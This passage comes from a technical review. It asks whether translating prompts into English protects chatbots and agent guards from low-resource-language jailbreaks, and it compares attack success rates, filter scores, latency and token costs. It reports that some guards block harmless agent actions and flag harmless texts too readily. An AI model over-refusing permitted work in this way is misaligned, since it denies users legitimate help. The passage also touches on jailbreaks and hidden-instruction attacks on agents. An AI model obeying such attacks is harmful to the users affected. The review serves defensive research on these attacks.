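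ChatGPT on plain MultiJail prompts and Qwen2.5 on AdvBench refused so reliably in English that perfect translation would have beaten the training. In the other four rows, the trained model was safer in other languages than the untrained model had been in English. Translation could have matched that only with some further benefit, such as rewording the attack. The difference is very large for Vicuna because the untrained model answered half of the harmful questions even in English. The comparison favors translation, since the last column assumes a perfect translator while the "after" column contains real measurements.

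Training can also fail. Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on another public version of Llama 3.1 8B, which its developers had trained with a method called MPO, and measured 3.9%, slightly worse than the original model's 3.3%. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, which made the models less safe.

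### Why the reductions cannot be ranked

The headline reductions are 42% for thinking in English, 73% for round-trip translation on Vicuna, and 96% for fine-tuning the same family of models. Their order depends partly on whether they are expressed relative to the original rate of unsafe answers or in percentage points. Self-Defence, for example, removed 61% of unsafe answers to plain prompts and only 26% of those to prompts with a jailbreak instruction. In percentage points, however, the reduction for jailbreak prompts was over three times as large (20.9 against 6.2).

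The starting rates also differ for reasons unrelated to the remedies. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate on MultiJail before any extra training (3.3%) than ChatGPT had after Self-Defence (4.0%). The two tests used the same prompts but different models and judges. Neuwinger and colleagues warn that their rates can't be compared with earlier MultiJail results because of the judge they used.

The language in which the judge reads an answer can change the measured success rate. *Obscure but Effective* reports a success rate against Claude 3.7 of 90% when the judge read the original answers and 100% when the evaluation included a translation step.

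The attacks also differ in how hard they are to stop. Yung and colleagues started with English prompts that an algorithm had refined until they worked, so almost any rewording was likely to break some of them. A plain request in Bengali doesn't depend on exact wording in this way, so a 73% reduction on the English attacks is weak evidence of how many Bengali requests the same translator would stop.

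The studies measured side effects on ordinary users in different ways or not at all. Yung and colleagues counted solved mathematics problems, Deng and colleagues used general multilingual questions, and Li, Shi and colleagues noticed shorter answers. The XSafety experiment included no harmless prompts. A chatbot that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero, so a reduction means little unless the same study shows that the system still answers harmless questions in the same languages.

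## Do safety filters work better on translated text?

In guard-only translation, design (a), a safety filter checks an English translation of each message while the chat model receives the original. The translation serves only to help the filter tell harmful messages from harmless ones. It usually helps with toxic comments, at least in languages with plenty of online text. There is less evidence on harmful requests to chatbots, and guard models that work directly in many languages are now an alternative to translation.

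### How to score a filter

A filter can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. A common score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare because they depend on the mix of harmful and harmless messages. Suppose a filter receives 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages, and flags 90 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 90%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and its precision is 67% (90 of 135), so its F1 is 0.77. On the 100 harmful messages alone, the same filter would have 100% precision and an F1 of 0.95. MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything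 would get a perfect F1 score on it.

Most filters give each text a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. AUC, which Ifebi and colleagues also used for their probes, measures how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones, without setting a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter with a good AUC can still have poor recall at the threshold an operator needs, such as one that allows only 1% false positives.

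### Toxic comments in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect*, the Meta study of toxic comments, offers the broadest comparison. It uses ten datasets of human-written comments that annotators labelled toxic or harmless. The researchers tested eight ready-made toxicity classifiers, all small models that only score text. To translate the comments, they used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, NLLB and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned for translation.

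Classifiers work best on text similar to their training data, so the researchers distinguished matched classifiers from unmatched ones. A matched classifier was trained on the same kind of comments as the test set, in the same language. An unmatched classifier was trained on other data, which is the usual situation in smaller languages. The table gives the best AUC for each type, with languages ordered by their number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text.

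| Language | Web documents (millions) | Original text, unmatched classifier | Original text, matched classifier | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
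| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Translation beat the unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, sometimes by a wide margin, as in Ukrainian and Turkish. It beat the matched classifiers in three of seven (Amharic, German and Turkish) and practically tied in French, Italian and Spanish. An operator without a classifier for the right language and type of text therefore has good reason to try translation first.

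However, the 13 wins are limited evidence that translation helps. A classifier that guessed at random should score about 0.5. In Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam and Tamil, both scores are below that, so translation only made a useless filter slightly less bad. These four languages and Hindi come from the same dataset, and results below 0.5 in all five suggest a problem with the labels or with how the researchers used them. Without the languages where every score is below 0.5, translation beat the unmatched classifiers in nine of the remaining ten, but none of the ten is a low-resource language.

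The comparison is also biased toward translation because the researchers chose the best pipeline after seeing the results, and they had many more translated pipelines to choose from. For example, only one of the eight classifiers supports Thai, while each of the five translators could be paired with several English classifiers. But this doesn't explain the whole advantage, since translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers ran the same 102-language classifier on both the original and the translated text.

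### Smaller gains in smaller languages

To see what determines how much translation helps, the researchers used the same English classifier for all translated text and the same multilingual classifier for all the originals. Translation helped more in languages with more web text and in languages with better machine translation. They warn that it could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. This is a problem for a defense against low-resource-language jailbreaks, because chat models tend to be least safe in the languages where translation helps the filter least. Amharic is an exception, with the least web text and an AUC of 0.99 after translation, but that result comes from a single dataset of 1,501 comments.

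Language models that act as judges may follow a different pattern. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to label comments as toxic or harmless, in the original language or after translating them into English itself. It was more accurate on its own translations in six of seven low-resource languages. This setup is similar to self-translation, design (d), and the result suggests that translating and judging in separate steps can help even without a better translator. A small English classifier was even more accurate on the same translations, again in six of the seven languages. However, the seven languages with the fewest documents include the five from the doubtful dataset, so the result needs the same caution.

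The version of Llama fine-tuned for translation refused less often, but it was part of the best pipeline only in Hebrew and Turkish. GPT-4o was part of the best pipeline in nine languages, the untuned Llama in six, and NLLB, which has no safety training that would make it refuse, in none. The pipeline needs a model that will translate toxic text, but a lower refusal rate doesn't make up for a weaker translation.

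Detecting toxic comments is also different from detecting harmful requests. A polite request for help making a weapon is harmful but contains nothing a toxicity classifier is meant to flag. Translation easily loses the slang, insults and tone that often make a comment toxic, but it is more likely to preserve a request's subject, which is mostly what makes the request harmful. Translation may therefore work better for a chatbot's guard than these results suggest, but this needs to be tested on harmful requests.

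### X-Guard's losses in translation

Upadhayay and Behzadan tested their filter, X-Guard, on 500 answers from a model without safety training, 273 of them unsafe. They used Google's translation service to translate the answers into 132 languages. X-Guard then translated each text back into English before its guard labelled it.

The guard classified 97.20% of the English originals correctly, but only 70.38% of the translated texts. Labelling every translated text unsafe would have been about 55% accurate. The guard missed 35% of the unsafe translated texts, up from 4% for the originals, and flagged 23% of the safe ones, up from 1%. The guard and the underlying texts were the same, so the two translations must have caused the drop in accuracy.

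They also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's guard model, which labels text in its original language. The table gives the percentage of correct labels in the languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports.

| Language | X-Guard (%) | Llama Guard 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
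| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |

Across the seven languages other than English, X-Guard averaged 77.8% and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.3%, so translation eliminated the lead X-Guard had in English. X-Guard did worst in French and Spanish, which are among the easiest languages to translate into English. This suggests a weak translator more than a flaw in the translation approach, and a better translator could probably bring the French score much closer to the English one. X-Guard also had an advantage in every language because the same group of AI judges labelled both its training data and the test, while Llama Guard 3 follows Meta's definition of unsafe.

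X-Guard did clearly better than Llama Guard 3 on mixed-language prompts. Upadhayay and Behzadan wrote 100 prompts that combined questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. Half of the prompts contained a harmful question between two harmless ones. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 labelled 62%. Llama Guard 3 does not officially support any of the five languages, and X-Guard's detector checks for harmful questions placed between harmless ones, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from translating and how much from splitting the prompt into questions.

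Neither experiment ran X-Guard's guard model on the original text. That would have been the most direct test of translation, and easy to run because the guard is based on Qwen2.5, a multilingual model. Upadhayay and Behzadan describe X-Guard as a proof of concept that needs more training before real use.

### Sentra-Guard's near-perfect scores

Hasan and colleagues report far better results for Sentra-Guard, which translates each prompt into English and then runs three checks on it. In their main test, it missed one of 24,145 harmful prompts and raised seven false alarms, including one about a bomb calorimeter, a laboratory instrument. They say the system works in more than 100 languages.

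The multilingual test covered English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, none of which is low-resource under the Common Crawl rule. Detection rates ranged from 94.3% to 99.5%, with false-positive rates of 0.6% to 2.1%. Detection was slightly lower outside English. For attacks aimed at GPT-4o, it was 99.1% in English, 98.7% in French and 97.5% in Arabic. For attacks on Mistral 7B, it was 96.5% in English and 94.3% in Arabic, which contradicts the statement in the paper's text that every combination exceeded 96%.

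There is also reason to doubt the headline figure. Hasan and colleagues say they set aside 15% of HarmBench-28K for testing. The dataset's name suggests it has about 28,000 prompts, so the test set would have roughly 4,200, far fewer than 24,145. If the 24,145 prompts include some used in training, the near-perfect score partly reflects memorization. The English detection rates in the multilingual test, 96.5% to 99.5%, are probably a better guide to performance on new attacks.

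Sentra-Guard calls its translation layer critical but reports no experiments without it. Only removing that layer would not be a fair comparison, because the trained classifier is an English model and would probably fail on Arabic. A fairer test would replace the classifier with a multilingual one and give it the original prompts. Without such a test, Sentra-Guard shows that a filter can work well on translations from major languages, but not that translation is better than the alternatives.

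### Guards that work in the original language

A native multilingual guard labels a message without translating it. This avoids the translation errors that hurt X-Guard's performance so much, but the guard has to recognize harm in every language it covers. Developers usually train such a guard on machine-translated English safety data, so they still rely on translation.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe a safety filter that covers 100 languages with only about half a billion parameters. They grouped the languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained the filter on 13 well-resourced languages spread across the groups. Training on Hindi, for example, is meant to also teach the filter to recognize harm in related languages such as Marathi.

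Bansal and Mishra tested the guard on six English safety datasets and machine translations of them. The larger version had an average F1 of 86.3 out of 100 in English. In 11 languages they class as low-resource, including Javanese and Hausa, its average was between 82.6 and 86.3, though its safety training had not included any of them. The drop from English was much smaller than X-Guard's, but the tests differ. On XSTest, a dataset designed to expose needless refusals, F1 was only 69.8, so some of the good results may come from the guard flagging too readily.

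PolyGuard supports 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, but the number of supported languages is a poor measure of quality. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested both guards in 11 languages on hateful statements that contain no slurs and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The table gives AUC for the guards and, for native speakers, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, which is roughly comparable.

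| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guards were better than the small one in most languages but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard had been trained on both Arabic and Hindi. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful Hindi statements, compared with 9% in English. PolyGuard missed fewer, but it flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless sentences in every language.

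All three guards are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech is outside their task. They probably do better on plain harmful requests. Still, the gap between English and Arabic shows how much a good translator might recover. Hindi written in Latin letters has a similar gap, but many language detectors do not recognize it, so a pipeline could fail before translation begins.

The same study tested a toxicity classifier from TextDetox, which also produced one of the classifiers in *Translate, then Detect*. The classifier's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in all 11 languages and was lowest in English. Translation into English cannot help a classifier that fails to recognize this kind of harm in English.

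Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to write a short explanation before it labels a prompt. They used 30,000 English examples and only 6,000 in other languages. On MultiJail, MrGuard's F1 was 97.4 in languages it had trained on and 96.2 in others, while Llama Guard 3 scored 78.9 and 75.3 on the same two groups. GuardReasoner, which also writes explanations but trained only on English, scored 91.9 and 78.3. Since MultiJail has no harmless prompts, the scores measure only how many attacks each guard caught. All the guards received the original text, so the test doesn't show how GuardReasoner would have done on English translations.

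MrGuard's training method also shows where translation is likely to fail. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite prompts with local slang, places and food, then used NLLB to translate the results into English. The less a translation resembled the original English prompt, the harder they considered the rewritten prompt. A translate-first filter would lose the most meaning on the harder prompts, which are probably closer to what real users write than a translated benchmark is.

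OmniGuard, described in *MULTIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), replaces a separate guard model with a small classifier that uses the chat model's own activations. It takes them from parts of the model where prompts with the same meaning produce similar activations in every language. In the paper's multilingual tests, OmniGuard was 11.57% more accurate than the strongest competing method. Operators need access to the model's internals, which rules out most rented models. OmniGuard may also be weak in the lowest-resource languages, since Ifebi and colleagues found that in some layers, activations for Yoruba and Zulu carried little information about harm.

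### The same texts with and without translation

Bansal and Mishra also report a small direct comparison on IndicSafe, a dataset in Indian languages whose safety labels reflect local norms. They ran CREST on both the original texts and English translations, but ran several other guards only on the translations because most of them don't support these languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

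| Guard | Languages supported | Original text | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller version | 100 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| CREST, larger version | 100 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| DuoGuard | 29 | – | 76.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | – | 82.2 |
| WalledGuard | 1 | – | 88.1 |
| PolyGuard, small version | 17 | – | 89.7 |
| PolyGuard, larger version | 17 | – | 91.4 |

Translation improved both versions of CREST by about three points, even though they were designed to make translation unnecessary. Translation also widens the choice of guards, which is the larger benefit. WalledGuard, an English-only guard about the same size as the larger CREST, scored six points higher on translated text than CREST did on the originals. The best version of PolyGuard was almost ten points ahead.

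This is some of the best evidence for design (a), because the guards were tested on the same texts and the dataset reflects local norms. But the results include only F1 scores, so they don't show whether the better guards also flagged fewer harmless texts. Translators also handle major Indian languages much better than Guarani or Hmong. In a language where the translator often fails, as X-Guard's did, a native guard could easily perform better.

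### Matching prompts against English examples

A filter can also compare a prompt with known attacks. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, collected 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and used a multilingual model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings in any language. The filter computes the embedding f(x) of a new prompt x and finds its closest match among the stored embeddings c:

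s(x) = max over c of f(x) · c

If the similarity s(x) is above a threshold, the filter blocks the prompt. The system needs neither a translator nor any further training.

The results depend on the type of attack. On a dataset of attacks that mostly follow familiar templates, the filter caught 92% of attacks in English and 79% to 88% in Russian, Chinese and Arabic, at a 1% false-positive rate. On a dataset with more varied harmful prompts, it caught only 3% to 6% in any language, including English. A plain harmful request in Zulu follows no jailbreak template, so this filter would probably miss it.

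By these figures, a perfect translation into English would raise the share of template attacks caught by 4 to 13 percentage points. It would not help with the varied prompts, because the filter fails on them equally in English. Sentra-Guard includes a similar check and does translate the prompt first, but Hasan and colleagues don't report how much that check contributes.

Alanova and colleagues also placed the filter in front of three chat models. It reduced successful attacks by an average of 96% on the dataset that supplied the stored examples, and by 19% on the most varied dataset. The 96% figure is hard to reconcile with a low false positive rate, since the filter caught only about a fifth to a quarter of attacks in the first dataset when limited to 1% false positives. In a separate analysis of the same data, the full collection of examples caught 98% of English attacks but also flagged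 80% of harmless English prompts.

### Guards for AI agents

AI agents take actions, such as sending emails, as well as answering prompts, so they need a different kind of filter. An agent guard checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether the language of the user's request affects these checks. The user is honest, and the attack comes from instructions hidden in a web page or file that the agent opens.

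The study took 1,220 labelled actions and translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, so any systematic change in a guard's decisions had to come from the language of the request. It also measured how often each guard's decision changed after a trivial change in spacing, and subtracted that rate from the results. The table shows some of the largest changes among the 19 guards, and one guard with no change.

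| Guard | Language of the request | Measure | English request (%) | Translated request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Amharic | Harmless actions blocked | 33.8 | 38.8 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | German | Harmless actions blocked | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | German | Harmless actions blocked | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Amharic | Attacks caught | 54.0 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | All five | Attacks caught | 97.7 | 97.7 |

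Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions when the request was not in English. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters caught a significantly smaller share of attacks. Small guards also changed their decisions more often in Swahili and Amharic than in French or German. The strongest commercial models' decisions hardly changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same decisions even when the researchers removed the user's request, so it did not need the request in this test, and its stability is weak evidence of how well it understands Amharic.

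Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating the request before the guard checks it as a possible remedy for over-blocking, but they did not test it. Their results give some reason to think it would help. Rewording requests in English changed the general-purpose guards' decisions very little, so the small wording changes in a good translation should do little harm. Some guards also seemed to react to a mismatch between a non-English request and an agent's English notes, which translation would remove.

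The possible gains are modest, however. Since the original requests were in English, a perfect translation would only return each guard to its English results. Nemotron 3.5 30B would still block a third of harmless actions, and Nemotron Nano 9B would still miss almost half of the attacks. ShieldAgent would block more harmless actions than it does without translation, because it blocked more of them in English than in any other language.

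## How much delay and cost does translation add?

At the speeds translation companies report, translating a short exchange into English and back adds roughly half a second to two seconds. At Google's standard price, it adds about five cents, which is more than an answer from many chat models costs. A cheap language model can do the same translation for less than a tenth of a cent. For languages that chat models process inefficiently, switching to English can even save time and money.

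### The stages of delay

In a full English pivot, design (c), each stage needs the result of the one before, so the times add up:

T = t_detect + t_in + t_check1 + t_model + t_check2 + t_back

- t_detect is the time to identify the language.
- t_in is the time to translate the prompt into English.
- t_check1 and t_check2 are the guard's checks of the prompt and the answer.
- t_model is the time the chat model takes to write its answer.
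- t_back is the time for the return translation.

A chatbot with a guard but no translation already spends time running the checks and the model. Translating through English therefore adds the time needed to detect the language, translate the prompt and translate the reply back (t_detect + t_in + t_back), minus any time the model saves by writing in English.

Guard-only translation, design (a), can hide most of this. The chat model works from the original message, so it can start writing while the translator and the guard are still busy. The system holds the text back until the guard has decided:

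wait for the first text = max(t_detect + t_in + t_check1, t_start)

where t_start is the time the model needs to produce something to show. If translation and checking take 0.9 seconds and the model needs a full second, the user waits no longer than before. The operator pays for some answers that the guard then blocks, but few prompts on an ordinary chatbot are harmful. An AI agent gains less from this arrangement, because it can't act until the guard has decided.

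### How fast translators are

Microsoft's *service limits* gives a typical response time of 150 to 300 milliseconds for texts of up to 100 characters, or one short sentence. Longer texts take longer. The translation vendor Language IO reports slower times in *API rate limits and load testing* but doesn't give the length of the texts. Its translation calls take 700 milliseconds on average and up to 1.5 seconds, and its language detection takes 167 milliseconds on average. At these averages, two translations and one detection would add about 1.6 seconds.

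Microsoft's standard translation models can take up to 15 seconds to respond, and its custom models up to two minutes. A pipeline therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when a translation doesn't arrive in time. If the rule is to send the untranslated prompt to the model, the defense fails whenever the translator is overloaded.

An operator can also run a dedicated model such as NLLB on its own machines, which avoids calling an outside service. The speed then depends on the hardware, the size of the model and the length of the text, so the operator has to measure it. A general language model writes its translation one token at a time, so at an assumed 100 tokens per second, a 150-token English translation would take 1.5 seconds, plus the time the model takes to start.

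### Sentra-Guard's 47 milliseconds

The translate-first filter Sentra-Guard appears to be much faster. Hasan and colleagues report that it takes an average of 47 milliseconds per prompt from end to end. The average varies by language and chat model, from 42 to 56 milliseconds, and is highest for Arabic prompts aimed at Mistral 7B.

The paper describes translation as part of the pipeline, so the 47 milliseconds should include it. But the paper doesn't name the translator or give a time for each stage, and it's doubtful that the timing covers a real translation call. English prompts skip translation, yet French, Spanish and Arabic prompts took only 2 to 6 milliseconds longer with the same chat model. Microsoft's translation service needs at least 25 times that extra time for a short sentence.

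The paper also reports that a baseline with only one of Sentra-Guard's three parallel checks, the one that judges intent, took 385 milliseconds, which is longer than the full system took. This is hard to explain, because a system that waits for all three checks can't finish before the slowest one, unless the two tests used different hardware or settings. The researchers may have translated the prompts beforehand and timed only part of the system. An operator planning a translate-first filter should expect a delay of hundreds of milliseconds.

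### Why the answer stops appearing word by word

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user can start reading after a fraction of a second. Translating the answer back into the user's language interferes with this because languages order their words differently. In Hindi, "You can use a mosquito net" becomes roughly "you mosquito-net use can". A translation system that has received only "You can use" can't yet translate "mosquito net", which comes second in the Hindi sentence. It can either wait or guess and risk having to change text the user has already read.

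The simplest pipeline, such as ServiceNow's, waits for the whole answer before translating it. Translating each sentence as soon as the model finishes it avoids much of this delay. The table compares the options for a 500-token answer. It assumes that the model starts after 0.5 seconds and writes 100 tokens per second, that the first sentence has 25 tokens, and that each system shows whole sentences. It uses Language IO's average times for detection and translation, and leaves out the guard's own time.

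| System | First text appears (s) | Answer complete (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 0.75 | 5.50 |
| Design (a), prompt check only | 0.87 | 5.50 |
| Design (a), prompt and answer checks | 1.45 | 6.20 |
| Design (c), translated sentence by sentence | 2.32 | 7.07 |
| Design (c), translated all at once | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Translating all at once adds 1.6 seconds to the total, but the user sees an empty screen for seven seconds. The actual wait is probably longer, since a whole answer takes longer to translate than a sentence.

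When the answer is split into sentences, the translator can't use later sentences as context, and it needs the earlier ones to get pronouns right. Splitting also increases the number of requests. Language IO caps its customers at 200,000 requests a month, which allows 100,000 exchanges if the prompt and answer take one request each, but only about 9,500 if each answer is split into 20 sentences. Google and Microsoft charge by the character, so splitting costs nothing extra with them unless the pipeline resends earlier sentences as context.

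### The price of one exchange

Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists $20 per million characters sent for its standard model, so translating a 600-character prompt and a 2,000-character answer costs 5.2 cents. Google's translation language model costs $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million of output, which comes to the same amount if the original and the translation are equally long. Microsoft's service costs half as much, at $10 per million characters, according to Turbo360's *AI Translator*, a third-party guide to Azure costs.

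Design (a) pays 1.2 cents to translate the prompt. If the guard also checks the answer in English, the total is again 5.2 cents.

The next table compares this with list prices from OpenAI and Google Cloud. It assumes four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, so the prompt is 150 tokens and the answer is 500. The last column shows the cost of translating both texts with the same model if the user's language needs twice as many tokens as English.

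| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Answering in English (cents) | Translating both texts (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 2.65 | 6.55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | 1.06 | 2.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Google's translation costs 5.2 cents, twice as much as an answer from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model in the table, and almost 200 times as much as one from GPT-6 Luna. Translating with Luna instead cuts the price to 0.07 cents. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose introductory price Google Cloud will double in January 2027, would translate the exchange for about a cent.

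Reasoning could change these comparisons, because many models reason before they answer and companies bill that reasoning as output. If GPT-6 Astra wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer would cost another 10 cents and translation would be a minor expense. A translator that reasons would also cost more than the table shows. A cheap translation model is worth using only if it translates the user's language well and doesn't refuse to translate harmful text.

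An outside translator also receives everything the user writes and, in design (c), every answer. This text can include medical or legal details. Microsoft says its service does not write submitted text to persistent storage. An operator can avoid involving another company by running its own translator or by using a second model from the company that supplies the chat model.

### Why English can be cheaper to process

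Companies charge for chat models by the token, and a model writes one token at a time. A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary built from the most frequent letter sequences in its training text. Most of that text is in English or another widely used language, so a common English word is often a single token, while a Telugu word may be split into many.

The same content used to need far more tokens in some languages than in others. Petrov and colleagues found differences of up to about 15 times in 2023, according to Somide's *The African Language Tax* (2026). Ahia and colleagues showed the same year that the price of equivalent content varied by an order of magnitude across languages, according to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026).

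Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies with more text from other languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared 997 sentences with their English versions. The table gives the average number of tokens per English token.

| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
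| Telugu | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Amharic | – | – | 5.91 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

The version of GPT-4 in the 2023 jailbreak studies used almost six times as many tokens for Bengali as for English. GPT-4o uses less than twice as many, so translating Bengali prompts into English now saves far fewer tokens than it would have then.

The ratio also depends on the model's tokenizer. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured 124 translations of news texts with the tokenizers of widely used models and found median ratios between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Hindi ranged from 1.34 on Google's Gemma 3 to 4.56 on Alibaba's Qwen3, and Khmer from 2.43 on Gemma 3 to 14.32 on Mistral's tokenizer. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a similar gap for Bengali, with ratios of 1.56 on GPT-4o and about 4.5 on Qwen2.5 and Mistral. An operator that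 runs one of the open models itself pays no fee per token, but more tokens still take more computing time and memory.

Somide measured African languages on GPT-5's tokenizer and found ratios of 1.54 for Swahili, 1.85 for Yoruba, 2.26 for Zulu and 7.36 for Amharic. These figures compare tokens per word, which exaggerates the cost in languages that pack more meaning into each word. That probably explains why Somide's figure for Amharic is higher than the 5.91 Churchill and Skiena found by comparing whole sentences on the GPT-4o tokenizer, which GPT-5 shares. The ratio also depends heavily on the model. Amharic's falls to 2.47 on Google's Gemma 4.

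Prices per token can't be compared directly between companies. Serval found that the tokenizer of recent Claude models split the English news texts into 84,000 tokens, while most others produced 52,000 to 54,000.

### When the saving covers the translation

Let C be the cost of handling an exchange in English, r the token ratio of the user's language, and K the cost of translation. Answering directly in the user's language costs r · C, while the full English pivot costs C + K. The pivot is cheaper when

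(r − 1) · C > K

With GPT-6 Astra, C is 2.65 cents, so at Google's translation price of 5.2 cents, r has to be above 2.96. The table applies this to five languages, using ratios for the GPT-4o tokenizer and texts of 600 and 2,000 characters in every language. The results therefore depend on GPT-6 splitting text in much the same way as GPT-4o. The figure for Khmer comes from Serval and the rest from Churchill and Skiena.

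| Language | Token ratio | Direct answer (cents) | Pivot with Google's translation (cents) | Pivot with GPT-6 Luna as translator (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.59 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Telugu | 1.96 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Amharic | 5.91 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 |

The pivot saves money only in Khmer and Amharic with Google's translation, but in all five languages with Luna, because an inexpensive model then reads and writes the language that needs more tokens. The saving disappears if the chat model is also cheap. When Luna both translates and answers, the pivot costs more than a direct answer in every language in the table.

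Design (a) doesn't provide this saving, because the chat model still reads and writes in the user's language. Design (b) saves money only on the prompt, which costs less than the response.

Time depends on the token ratio in the same way. At a ratio of 2, the 500-token English answer from the earlier example becomes 1,000 tokens in the user's language, and a direct answer takes 10.5 seconds to complete. The sentence-by-sentence pivot takes 7.1 seconds, although its first sentence still appears later. A language model used as the translator also has to generate those 1,000 tokens, so it must run twice as fast as the chat model to keep up with the English text. A small model may well be that fast.

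#### Long conversations

A chatbot usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. Serval points out that without caching, the cumulative cost of input grows with the square of the number of turns, and so does the extra cost of a language that needs more tokens for the same text. If the defense saves its English translations, it has to translate each message only once.

Suppose a conversation with GPT-6 Astra consists of 20 exchanges of the size used above, in a language with a ratio of 2. Answering directly would cost $1.77 more than answering in English, while Google's translation would cost $1.04. Translating costs more for a single exchange but becomes cheaper from the ninth exchange on. However, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has cached from earlier turns. If the system caches the whole history, the extra cost of answering directly falls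 to about $0.77, and Google's translation costs more than it saves.

### The share of non-English traffic

Only messages in other languages need translation, so the average cost depends on how common they are:

average added cost per exchange = d + p · K

where p is the share of exchanges the pipeline translates and d is the cost of detecting the language. The detector has to check English messages too, and this can cost more than the translation. Google includes detection in the price of a translation but charges for separate detection requests at the normal rate. Sending every 600-character prompt to Google just to identify its language would cost 1.2 cents each time. A small detector on the operator's own machines costs almost nothing.

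The table shows how much translation adds to the cost of a million exchanges, before subtracting any savings on tokens. The column for GPT-6 Luna assumes a token ratio of 2.

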